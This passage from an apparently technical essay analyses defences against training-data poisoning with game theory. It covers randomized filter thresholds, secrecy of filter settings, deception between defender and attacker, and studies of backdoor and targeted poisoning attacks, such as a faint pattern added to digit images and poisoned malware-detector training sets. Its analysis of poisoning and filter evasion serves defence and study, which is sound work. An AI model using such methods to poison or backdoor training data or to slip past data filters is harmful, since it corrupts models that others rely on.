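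The payoffs have the same form as in the filter game, except that Γ is the penalty for false alarms instead of lost data, and each type k has its own damage curve Eₖ. The defender draws a threshold tᵢ from a list, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ, and keeps it for one period. The attacker knows the list but not which threshold was drawn, and picks a threshold tⱼ from the list to stay just within. The model assumes that an attacker who sets off the alarm gains nothing. Umsonst and colleagues concede that this assumption is strong for a plant and mostly favours the defender. It seems safer for a data filter, which removes the poison before training.

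The defender gives each type a probability πₖ. One type can stand for no attack at all, with Eₖ = 0. An equilibrium in which the defender randomizes exists if and only if:

Γ(tₘ₋₁) ≤ Γ(tₘ) + Σₖ πₖEₖ(tₘ)

The left side is the loss from false alarms at the second-loosest threshold. The right side is the total loss at the loosest threshold when every attacker type does as much damage as it can. If the right side is smaller, the loosest threshold gives a lower loss than any other, whatever the attackers do, so the defender always uses it.

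If the only possible attacker in the loose/strict game is the saboteur, who attacks with probability π, the condition becomes 3 ≤ 10π. The defender should therefore use the strict filter only if the chance of an attack is at least 30%. Above 30%, the best mixture uses the strict filter 60% of the time, however likely the attack is.

One way to solve a Bayesian game is to list every combination of moves by the different types, but six thresholds and five types already give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Umsonst and colleagues show that a linear program is enough. The defender's part of it chooses the probabilities pᵢ of the thresholds, and a number vₖ for each type, to:

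minimize Σᵢ pᵢΓ(tᵢ) + Σₖ πₖvₖ, subject to

Eₖ(tⱼ) × P(t ≥ tⱼ) ≤ vₖ for every type k and every threshold tⱼ

p₁ + … + pₘ = 1, and no probability is negative

In the solution, vₖ is the most damage that type k can expect to do. The problem is this easy because the defender loses what each type gains, plus the losses from false alarms, which the attacker can't affect. The model therefore covers a defender who doesn't know what kind of damage the attacker wants to do.

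If there is only one type, the solution has a closed form. The defender's mixture follows Ou and Samavi's condition, P(t ≥ tⱼ) = E(a) / E(tⱼ), where a is the strictest threshold in the mixture. The attacker's density f(r) from the filter game becomes a list of probabilities:

probability that the attacker picks tⱼ = [Γ(tⱼ₋₁) − Γ(tⱼ)] / E(tⱼ), for tⱼ > a

The attacker picks a with the remaining probability, and a is the strictest threshold for which that remainder isn't negative.

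Umsonst and colleagues test the method on a simulated system of four water tanks, with one type of attacker for each tank. They describe each threshold by the average time between false alarms, which is longer for a looser threshold:

| Time steps between false alarms | Relative damage | Probability if all tanks are equally likely targets | Probability if tanks 1 and 2 are the likely targets |
|---|---|---|---|
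| 100 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 50% | 33.3% |

Attacks on tanks 1 and 2 do more damage, so a defender who expects them adds a stricter threshold and accepts more false alarms. The first mixture is the same whether the defender is sure of an attack or thinks there is a 40% chance of one.

This example is easy because the damage to each tank is the threshold times a constant for that tank. When a threshold rises, all four types gain in the same proportion, so the closed form for one type still gives the right mixture. The saboteur and the fraudster are harder to defend against together because the saboteur gains much more than the fraudster by moving outward.

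The model also needs a damage curve and a probability for each type of attacker. Umsonst and colleagues can calculate the damage from the physics of the tanks, and they suggest taking the probabilities from a risk assessment. The owner of a training set would have to measure a separate curve for each type of poisoner and would have little evidence about how common each type is.

### Attackers who need to be accepted

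In the blockchain program described earlier, an attacker earns nothing unless the program accepts their report. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues show that the program's owner can sometimes exploit this by loosening the rule for accepting reports. Their paper extends the framework that *Game of Coding* (2024) introduced for single-number results. Older ways of checking outsourced calculations require honest computers to outnumber dishonest ones. The game of coding drops this requirement but assumes that dishonest participants want to be paid.

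In the model, an honest report is always within a distance of 1 of the true result. Two honest reports can therefore be 2 apart, so t, the largest gap the program accepts, has to be at least 2. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues find the best t by *backward induction*, which means solving the last move first:

1. For a given t, calculate the largest error the attacker can cause at each probability of acceptance.
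2. Find the combination of error and acceptance that the attacker likes best.
3. Repeat this for other values of t, and publish the one whose outcome is best for the program's owner.

In one example, each result is a point on a plane. The owner's payoff is 25 times the probability of acceptance, minus the average squared error of accepted results. The attacker's payoff is log(error) + 0.85 × log(probability of acceptance).

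| Threshold t | Reports accepted | Average squared error | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.6% | 1.56 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 79.8% | 5.54 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 94.2% | 13.30 | 10.2 |

A false report at a distance of t − 1 from the truth always passes, and one beyond t + 1 never does. Under the strict rule, t = 2, moving the report from 1 to 3 multiplies its squared distance by nine, so the attacker accepts a high risk of rejection for a larger error. At t = 8, moving it from 7 to 9 raises the squared distance by only about two-thirds, so the attacker avoids the risk. At t = 5 the owner tolerates a larger error than at t = 2 but gets a usable result much more often, a trade that Akbari Nodehi and colleagues compare to a bribe.

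Loosening the rule doesn't always help the owner. In another example, each result is a list of 25 numbers, and the owner's payoff is the probability of acceptance divided by the squared error. The strictest rule, t = 2, is best here, although the program accepts only 23% of the reports. If the owner instead divides by the square root of the squared error, the looser rule t = 4 is best.

This argument for a looser rule does not apply well to ordinary data filters. The blockchain program gets no result when it rejects a pair of reports, so its owner wants the attacker's report to be accepted. An ordinary filter helps the owner by removing poison, and the poisoner usually loses no payment when this happens. The argument might apply to a company that pays people to label data in pairs and has to discard an honest label whenever the two disagree.

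To predict the attacker's response, the owner must also know how the attacker trades error against acceptance. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule without this knowledge, and proves bounds on the algorithm's accuracy and the number of samples it needs. The paper evaluates only the final rule, while *Learning from Acceptance* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) also counts the losses from poor thresholds the owner tries along the way.

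When the owner learns from the attacker's behavior, the attacker has a reason to mislead them. In the example on the plane, the attacker's payoff is 1.52 at t = 5 and 2.54 at t = 8, so they would gain if they could make t = 8 look best during the learning phase. According to *Game of Coding* (2026), a survey of the framework, the analysis of unknown attackers assumes that the attacker responds optimally in each round without looking ahead. Whether an attacker who does look ahead could manipulate the owner's learning is an open question.

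The earlier papers also assume that the attacker's error is independent of the true result, although a real attacker could choose the error based on that result. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) proves that doing so gives the attacker no advantage.

### A backdoor game

Although a backdoor attacker also wants the model to work well on ordinary inputs, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, turn the contest into a zero-sum game by making ordinary accuracy a condition instead of a goal:

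attacker's payoff = attack success rate if clean accuracy is above a floor, and 0 otherwise

defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff)

A backdoor attacker needs the model to perform well, because an owner will discard a model that performs badly, along with its backdoor. Kallas and colleagues set the minimum performance at 90%.

The game was tested on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The attacker adds a faint pattern, either a wave or a ramp (a gradual change in brightness), to some training images of the digit 3, leaving their labels correct. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to other digits so that the network reads them as 3s. The defender estimates the pattern and subtracts it from incoming images, rather than filtering the training data. If the pattern is stronger or more images are poisoned, the network learns the backdoor more reliably, but the pattern is also easier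 to estimate.

In the smallest version of the game, the attacker chooses only the strength of the pattern in training and in use, and the defender chooses how strongly to subtract it. Some equilibria are pure and others mixed. In one mixed equilibrium, where half of the 3s contain the pattern, the attacker uses a very faint pattern 91% of the time and stronger ones otherwise. The defender subtracts weakly 72% of the time and at full strength 27% of the time. Kallas and colleagues conclude that neither side should always use its full power.

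They also solved two larger versions, including cases where the defender subtracts the wrong pattern. The attacker's expected payoffs are:

| | Both use the wave | Both use the ramp | Attacker uses the wave, defender subtracts the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker also chooses how many 3s to poison** | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.119 |
| **Defender also chooses how many images to clean** | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.095 |

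A payoff of about 0.1 seems to mean the backdoor hardly works. In one equilibrium, the network labels 10.5% of clean images as 3s but misclassifies only 3.2% of them, so most of the 10.5% must be real 3s. Real 3s make up about a tenth of the test images, so even a perfect network would give the attacker a payoff of about 0.1. The differences in the table are too small to show which strategies would matter against a working backdoor.

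The payoffs also reward the defender for ruining the model. When all the 3s contain the wave, the defender subtracts so strongly that accuracy falls to 86%, compared with 99% for a clean network. The owner rejects the model, both sides score 0, and Kallas and colleagues count this as a win for the defender. A real owner would have wasted the training and have no model to use. If the payoffs included that loss, the game would be general-sum, and the defender would have a reason to subtract less. Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-sum game can't represent outcomes in which both sides lose, and leave general-sum versions to future work.

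### Attackers who make mistakes

All these models assume that the attacker, whatever their aim, finds the best response. Umsonst and colleagues even assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities for each type. *Adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, does without such shared knowledge. The defender doesn't look for an equilibrium but forecasts the attack:

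1. Describe the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as probability distributions.
2. Draw many simulated attackers from these distributions and work out what each would do.
3. Treat the share of simulated attackers who choose each move as its probability, and pick the defense with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose half of the simulated saboteurs in the loose/strict game choose far poison. The loose filter then loses 7 on average and the strict filter loses 5, so the defender always filters strictly. An attacker who expects this will use near poison and raise the loss to 7, which is worse than the 5.8 the equilibrium mixture guarantees.

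The method's main weakness is that its forecast depends on what attackers believe about the defender. Those beliefs depend on what attackers think the defender expects of them, and so on without end. The analyst has to stop at some level of this reasoning and has little data on real poisoners to help choose that level.

*Quantal response* models keep the game but let the attacker make mistakes. If U(j) is the attacker's expected payoff from move j, the attacker chooses it with probability proportional to:

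e^(λU(j))

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. The more a mistake lowers the attacker's payoff, the less likely the attacker is to make it. Against a very careless saboteur, with λ = 0.1, the defender in the loose/strict game does best by always filtering strictly, with an expected loss of 5.4. If the saboteur is actually careful, this defender also loses 7.

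*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to decoys in computer networks. The defender publicly commits to probabilities for where to place a decoy, and the attacker picks a machine to attack. The standard solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between several targets picks the one the defender prefers. In a network of 16 machines, that solution left the attacker indifferent between five targets, some of which were worse for the defender to lose. The standard analysis predicted a payoff of −76.92 for the defender, but the actual payoff was about −77.4 against attackers who spread their choices over the five.

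Planning for quantal attackers avoided some of this loss, beating the standard solution by 0.03 to 0.49 points for all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ in this network. One fixed plan also beat the standard solution against most attackers whose mistakes followed a different pattern, though it did slightly worse against some who usually or always chose a single best target. These gains are small, but in another version of the game, with older severity scores for the same vulnerabilities, the standard analysis overstated the defender's payoff by about 17 points.

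Ties like these don't matter in the zero-sum threshold game, where the defender loses the same whichever tied distance the attacker picks, but they can matter a great deal in general-sum games. In the earlier vehicle example, defending slightly more than 80% of the time was supposed to deter attacks and cut the defender's loss to about 0.08. But then attacking is only slightly worse for the attacker than not attacking, so an attacker who makes small mistakes would attack nearly half the time, and the defender's loss would be about 0.18. With λ = 10, always defending would lower it to 0.13.

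The main weakness of quantal models is that somebody has to choose λ. Rahman and colleagues take typical values from experiments where people played physical security games, and these values may not fit a poisoner who uses software to search for the best attack. Their attacker also plays only once, so it never learns from a mistake.

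## Is keeping the filter's settings secret a sound defense?

An attacker who doesn't know how the filter works will make mistakes, which gives the owner an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. But the owner could hide any of four things:

- the type of filter, meaning the rule that scores each example;
- a fixed threshold, which the owner sets once and keeps;
- the distribution from which the owner draws thresholds;
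- the secret draw, meaning the threshold that actually comes up.

The value of secrecy is very different for each of the four.

### Two views of what attackers know

Steinhardt and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details of a system, citing a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on stealing models through prediction services. This claim is somewhat weaker for filters, which are harder to study. A prediction service answers every query immediately, while a poisoner may see a filter's effects only after the owner retrains the model, if at all.

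Ou and Samavi say that in practice the attacker doesn't know the filter's threshold in advance, but they accept that an attacker could collect data similar to the owner's and use it to plan the attack. They criticize the 2017 work for considering only a filter of fixed, known strength.

I think these positions are closer than they look, because Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender one secret, the key. The attacker in Steinhardt and colleagues' model knows the defender's algorithm. If that algorithm picked its threshold at random, the attacker would know the distribution but not the threshold drawn, and Ou and Samavi's equilibrium requires no more secrecy than that.

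The real disagreement is about an owner who uses a single fixed threshold. For that case, Ou and Samavi's own experiments make the same assumption as Steinhardt and colleagues, that the attacker knows the threshold. The reported gains from mixing thresholds are therefore gains over a published threshold. Ou and Samavi didn't test a single threshold that stays hidden, or a mixture where the attacker learns which threshold was drawn.

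### What a leak costs

In the earlier worked example with c = 1, poison at distance r does damage r, and a filter at threshold t adds 1 − t to the loss by removing genuine data. The best mixture of thresholds gives an expected loss of 0.632.

By the minimax theorem, publishing that mixture does not hurt the defender. Hiding it helps very little, because an attacker who doesn't know the mixture can pick any distance between 0.368 and 1 and do as well as one who does. The attacker does worse only at distances below 0.368.

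A leaked draw is another matter. The attacker puts the poison exactly at t, and the loss is t + (1 − t) = 1, whichever threshold came up. For other values of c, a leak can leave the defender worse off than if they had never randomized:

| c | Mixture, draw secret | Best published threshold | Mixture, draw leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.5 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 1 | 1.090 |

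An owner who suspects that draws sometimes leak can work out when to stop randomizing. At c = 0.5, the mixture beats the best published threshold when the chance of a leak is below 25%. At c = 2 the limit is about 70%, and at c = 1 the mixture is never worse than the best published threshold. In the game with a loose and a strict filter, the owner should use the 60/40 mixture if the chance of a leak is below 50%, and always filter strictly if it is higher.

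Suppose the owner secretly sets t = 0.9, with c = 1. An attacker who assumes there is no filter puts the poison at 1, where the filter removes it, and the owner loses only 0.1, far less than with the mixture. But an attacker who guesses 0.9 causes a loss of 1.0. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because poison anywhere between 0.532 and 0.9 causes a larger loss than the mixture's average. If the attacker always either hits 0.9 or overshoots, the hidden threshold gives a lower average loss than the mixture only when the chance of overshooting is above 41%.

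The game doesn't include a probability that an attacker will overshoot, so an owner who keeps a fixed setting hidden is relying on the attacker's ignorance without being able to calculate how much protection it gives. A fresh random draw works more like a cryptographic key. The owner can calculate its protection even if the attacker knows everything else, and can draw again after a leak. The protection is much weaker than a key's, though, because a poisoner who doesn't know the draw still does 0.368 of damage on average, while a good cipher is practically unbreakable without its key.

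The owner also has to redraw the setting regularly. If the owner keeps one draw for ten rounds and the attacker discovers it after three, the average loss is about 0.89, even if the attacker achieves no more than 0.632 per round before then.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a defender who places sensors on the routes to valuable targets. It compares attackers who see nothing, attackers who see the probabilities of each placement, and attackers who see the actual placement. When one side's gain is always a fixed multiple of the other's loss, the defender does no worse if attackers see the probabilities than if they see nothing. Letting attackers see the actual placement never helps the defender and can hurt.

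One of their examples has two targets, one route to each, and a single perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each attack detected and loses 1 for each attack missed. An attacker who can see the sensor attacks only the target on the route without it, so the defender's payoff is −1. If the attacker knows only that the sensor is equally likely to be on either route, the best plan is to attack both targets. One attack fails and the other succeeds, so the defender's payoff is 0.

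Hiding the placement also makes the attacker's planning harder. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best attack against a hidden placement is NP-hard. In their tests, planning a route against each possible placement separately found the best overall response in only 53.8% of cases, but a better search found it in 99.2%, so this difficulty is not a reliable defense. The simple threshold game poses almost no such difficulty, because the attacker chooses only a distance.

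### How settings get out

Researchers and builders of open datasets often release their filtering code so that others can check and reuse it, which reveals the type of filter and any fixed threshold. If the owner randomizes the settings, the code reveals the distribution they are drawn from, which is harmless in a zero-sum game. But if the code includes the random seed and the owner reuses that seed, it also reveals the settings drawn.

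An attacker can also learn the settings from an insider. Korzhyk and colleagues, discussing physical security, note that attackers may act without knowing the defense if information is hard to obtain and no insider is available. Anyone with access to a filter's configuration can read a stored threshold.

An attacker can also learn the filter's threshold through repeated submissions, though Brückner and Scheffer's conditions rule out such probing. The attacker learns it faster if the site tells users which of their submissions it rejected than if it silently drops them. If the owner draws a new threshold for every batch, the attacker can learn only the distribution of thresholds.

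The owner of a training set, unlike the operator of a live detector, can wait until all the data has arrived and the dataset is closed before drawing the filter's threshold. Insiders can't leak the threshold before then because it hasn't been drawn. Once the model is trained, the owner can even publish the threshold, since the next batch will face a new one. This also makes it much easier to defend Ou and Samavi's assumption that the attacker doesn't know the threshold ahead of time.

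Drawing a new filter setting each round protects the average loss, but it does little against an attacker who needs to get through only once. At c = 1, the mixture switches the filter off 36.8% of the time, so an attacker who puts poison at the very edge in every round has a 90% chance of getting it past the filter at least once in five rounds. The average loss already accounts for this if the attacker is a saboteur, but one poisoned release may be enough to plant a backdoor. Against a backdoor attacker, the owner should care about the chance that at least one release is poisoned.

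The type of filter is the hardest secret to replace. An owner can redraw a threshold instantly, but a new scoring rule takes work, and there may not be another good one. Hiding the rule also doesn't help against poison that evades all the likely rules, such as that of Koh and colleagues.

### When it pays to be seen

In a general-sum game, publishing the distribution can be a positive advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example that fits a filter well if we rename the moves. Each cell shows the defender's payoff and then the attacker's, and higher is better:

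| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient filter** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Strict filter** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender gets 1 more from the lenient filter, whatever the attacker does. If the choice is secret, the attacker can therefore predict that the filter will be lenient and attacks, so the defender gets 1. If the defender instead publicly commits to using the strict filter half the time, the attacker expects 0.5 from either attacking or holding back. Using the strict filter slightly more often makes holding back the better choice for the attacker, and the defender then gets about 2.5.

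Secrecy hurts this defender because it leaves them free to be lenient, and the attacker knows it. Promising to be strict half the time would help only if the attacker could check the promise, perhaps through published code or an outside audit. As with random thresholds for intrusion detectors, deterrence also requires an attacker who loses something by failing, and a poisoner usually loses nothing.

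Korzhyk and colleagues describe ARMOR, a program that randomizes checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar program for US air marshals. The designers of both assume that attackers can watch for long enough to learn the probabilities, so they treat only the patrols' locations on a given day as secret.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a broad class of patrol games, the defender's best public commitment is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The main condition is that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover only some of them. A threshold filter fails this condition because it can't remove poison at 0.7 while keeping poison at 0.9. The result also does not hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once, which is roughly what a poisoner does by spreading poison over several distances.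 The earlier argument, that the basic threshold game has the same solutions as a zero-sum game, is therefore safer for filters.

Hiding the mixture also means the attacker has to know more about the defender. If the probabilities are published, the attacker needs only those, but otherwise they have to work out what the defender would choose, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider it much harder to justify the assumption that an attacker knows these in practice. A poisoner would have to know, for example, how much the owner minds losing genuine data.

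Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, argue that the standard model of commitment overestimates how much adversaries can observe and ignores what a defender can gain by choosing which private information to reveal. They study the trade-off between secrecy and commitment in a game where the defender disguises some of their resources. The owner of a training set might similarly announce a filter but keep a second check behind it secret. Showing too much is also risky, because an owner who visibly guards one data source more heavily than the rest reveals to attackers which source matters most.

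### Honest contributors need to know the rules

Attackers aren't the only people who respond to a filter. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study classifiers such as credit scores, where the people being judged adjust their features to get a better result. If the lender hides the rule, applicants try to learn it and then adjust to what they have learned. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity*:

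price of opacity = error with the rule hidden − error with the rule published

In both cases the lender uses a rule designed to withstand such adjustments. The paper gives a condition that guarantees a positive price, and recommends transparency when that condition holds.

A made-up example shows how hiding a rule can increase errors. A lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more reliable, so the lender sets the bar at 60. If the bar is public, everyone with a true score of 50 or more reaches it, nobody else can, and the lender makes no mistakes. If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 55, those with true scores from 50 to 55 raise their scores only to 55, and those from 55 to 60 don't adjust theirs. The lender wrongly rejects both groups. If they make up 20% of applicants, the price of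 opacity (the increase in the error rate from hiding the rule) is 20 percentage points.

The lender's rule went wrong because it relied on people responding to it. A data filter can have the same problem if genuine contributors want their data accepted. A company that buys labelled images, or a medical database that collects records from many hospitals, gets more usable data if contributors know what the filter rejects. In the threshold game, publishing the rule lowers the clean-data cost Γ but may also raise the poison effect E, so the owner has to compare the two. On the open web, publishing the rule would do little to lower Γ, because most people whose pages end up in a training set never think about the filter.

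### Can the owner lie?

Instead of keeping the threshold secret, a defender could announce a false one. In the example with c = 1, suppose the owner announces a threshold of 0.9 but uses 0.8. If the attacker believes the announcement, they put the poison at 0.9, the filter removes it, and the owner loses 0.2. If the attacker works out the real threshold, they put the poison at 0.8 and the owner loses 1.

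A rational attacker has no reason to believe such an announcement, since in a zero-sum game the defender gains whenever the attacker is misled. The attacker can ignore it and draw r from their own equilibrium mixture, which guarantees that the defender's expected loss is at least 0.632 whatever the threshold. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) rules out false announcements of strategy for a similar reason, because a victim could detect the lie by asking whether a rational player would use the announced strategy.

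Their deceiver lies about the payoffs instead. "Honey-X" refers to decoys such as honeypots, which are fake servers that attract intruders. The deceiver knows the true table of losses but shows the victim an altered one. Both players know how large the alterations can be, and the victim has no other information about the true table.

The loose/strict game shows how this can work. In the true table, the strict filter costs 3 points in lost genuine data. Suppose the owner claims that it costs 5:

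| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose filter** | 10 | 4 |
| **Strict filter, true loss** | 3 | 7 |
| **Strict filter, announced loss** | 5 | 9 |

The attacker's safest strategy is to use far poison 30% of the time in the true game and 50% of the time in the announced game. The owner expects the attacker to believe the announcement, so always uses the strict filter. If the attacker does believe it, the owner loses 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 on average, compared with 5.8 in an honest game. If the attacker isn't fooled and uses only near poison, the owner loses 7.

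Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that deception cannot improve the outcome a deceiver can guarantee. The victim might happen to play the right strategy for the true game, so a deceiver who wants the best guarantee has to play the honest equilibrium, here the 60/40 mixture with a loss of 5.8. Deception helps only if the deceiver can predict how the victim will respond.

Their more surprising result is that suspicion doesn't protect a victim who wants the best guaranteed payoff. The worst lie within the limit lowers every strategy's guaranteed payoff by the same amount, so the victim should act the same way whether they trust the table or expect that lie. In simulations on 100 random games with five moves for each side, the deceiver's gain rose with the size of the lie allowed.

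This result depends on the deceived player knowing only the announced table, which is doubtful for data poisoning. An attacker with similar data can train their own model and measure how much damage poison does. The owner could more plausibly lie about Γ, as in the example, because only the owner knows how much they value the data they discard. But poisoners rarely study an owner's published Γ and then solve a game, so lying would probably have little practical benefit.

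Attackers can also deceive defenders. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs may try to learn them by watching how the attacker responds to different defenses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can defeat this by responding as if they had different payoffs. The defender then usually ends up with a *maximin strategy*, which secures the best guaranteed result against any attacker and which the defender could have calculated without watching anyone.

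### What ignorance costs a poisoner

The games so far estimate the value of secrecy against an attacker who reasons perfectly from what they know. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured how well a real attack works when the attacker is missing information. They argue that tests which overestimate the attacker give a misleading picture of the threat. FAIL stands for the four things they vary: the attacker's knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training instances, and the attacker's leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change.

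Their attack is targeted. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, it adds harmless-looking apps to the training set so that the detector will miss one particular malicious app. The poison made up at most 0.5% of the training data. They also attacked a neural network that classifies images. An attacker with limited knowledge has to plan on a substitute model and hope that the poison also works on the real one. The table shows how often it did:

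| What the attacker knows | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 70% |
| Only some of the features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| Not the exact algorithm or network design | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Only some of the training data | 27% | 68% |

Hiding features nearly stopped the attack on the malware detector. An attacker who knew 20% of the features succeeded 3% of the time, and one who knew 60% succeeded only 12% of the time. Hiding the algorithm was much less effective. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies already tend to keep features secret rather than algorithms, and these results support that choice.

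Limited knowledge also led the attackers to overestimate their success. The attacker with 20% of the features saw the attack work on their substitute model 79% of the time. An attacker who gets no feedback from the real system might continue a useless attack, which is another reason for an owner not to tell users what the filter rejected.

For the image classifier, secrecy made little difference. The features were pixels, and the ones hidden from the attacker lay around the edge of the picture, where they matter less. An attacker using a different network design could also tell well enough which images the victim's network would treat as similar. So the value of secrecy depends heavily on the system, and a result for malware may not carry over to other systems.

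Limiting what attackers can change worked without secrecy. In one test the attacker knew everything about the malware detector but could alter only the features taken from an app's manifest, a file that lists its components and permissions. This restriction cut the attacker's success rate from 50% to 32%. In a system that predicts which organizations will suffer data breaches, the success rate was 63% for one type of attacker and 5% for another who could influence fewer features. Restrictions like these still work after the owner publishes them, so by Kerckhoffs's standard they are a better defense than a secret. Restricting attackers didn't help with images, where those who could alter only part of each picture did slightly better than those who could alter all of it.

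These experiments varied what the attacker knew about the model and the data, not what it knew about a filter's threshold. Koh and colleagues came a little closer to testing that by letting the attacker misjudge how the owner trains the model. They planned attacks on the Enron spam classifier under one set of assumptions, then changed the training method, the loss function or the *regularization* (a penalty that keeps the parameters w small).

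Most of the attacks still worked. When the owner used much weaker regularization than the attacker expected, one attack still produced an error of 22% against the filter that measures distance to the class average, though another produced less than 10%. Stronger regularization generally made things worse for the owner. The model could no longer fit both the poison and the genuine emails, so it fitted the genuine emails less well.

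The exception was the filter that scores each example by a preliminary model's loss. When the owner changed the training method or the loss function, this filter considerably reduced the damage from all three attacks. Unlike a distance filter's scores, its scores depend on how the owner trains the model, so an attacker who is wrong about the training will misjudge which poisoned examples will pass.

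This gives owners some reason to keep their training details private if they use a loss-based filter. But the tests don't show that the protection would last, because the attackers planned for one version of the training and had no chance to adjust. A real attacker might prepare for several versions or leave a wider margin.

### Does it help to see the clean data first?

An owner could also hide the genuine training data. Steinhardt et al. and Koh et al. both let the attacker see all of it before choosing the poison. Statisticians call such an attacker *adaptive*. An *oblivious* attacker must choose how to corrupt the data before the sample is drawn, knowing only what kind of data to expect.

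Seeing the sample often gives an attacker little advantage. In the earlier example of 10,000 coin tosses, an adaptive attacker who could change 100 of them made tails the majority about 98% of the time. An oblivious attacker can secretly replace the coin with one that lands heads 49% of the time. That also removes about 100 heads on average and succeeds about 98% of the time.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a general version of this for every type of corruption in its framework, including adding and changing examples. Roughly, if a learner can perform a task despite an oblivious attacker, some learner can perform it despite an adaptive one, although it may need more data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues had conjectured this in an earlier paper and proved it in two special cases, including the one where the attacker can only add examples.

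The extra data can be substantial. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is unavoidable for at least one standard problem, testing the mean of data that follow a bell curve. The number of examples needed against an adaptive attacker grows as a higher power of the size of the problem than the number needed against a non-adaptive one.

The theorem doesn't imply that any particular filter is equally safe against both attackers, because the learner that copes with the adaptive one may be a different learner. The guarantee must hold against every attacker of the given type, including one who knows exactly how the learner works, so it doesn't depend on hiding the algorithm. An owner who can collect plenty of data therefore gains little, in principle, from hiding it. An owner with a small dataset who can't get more data may still have a good reason to keep the algorithm secret.
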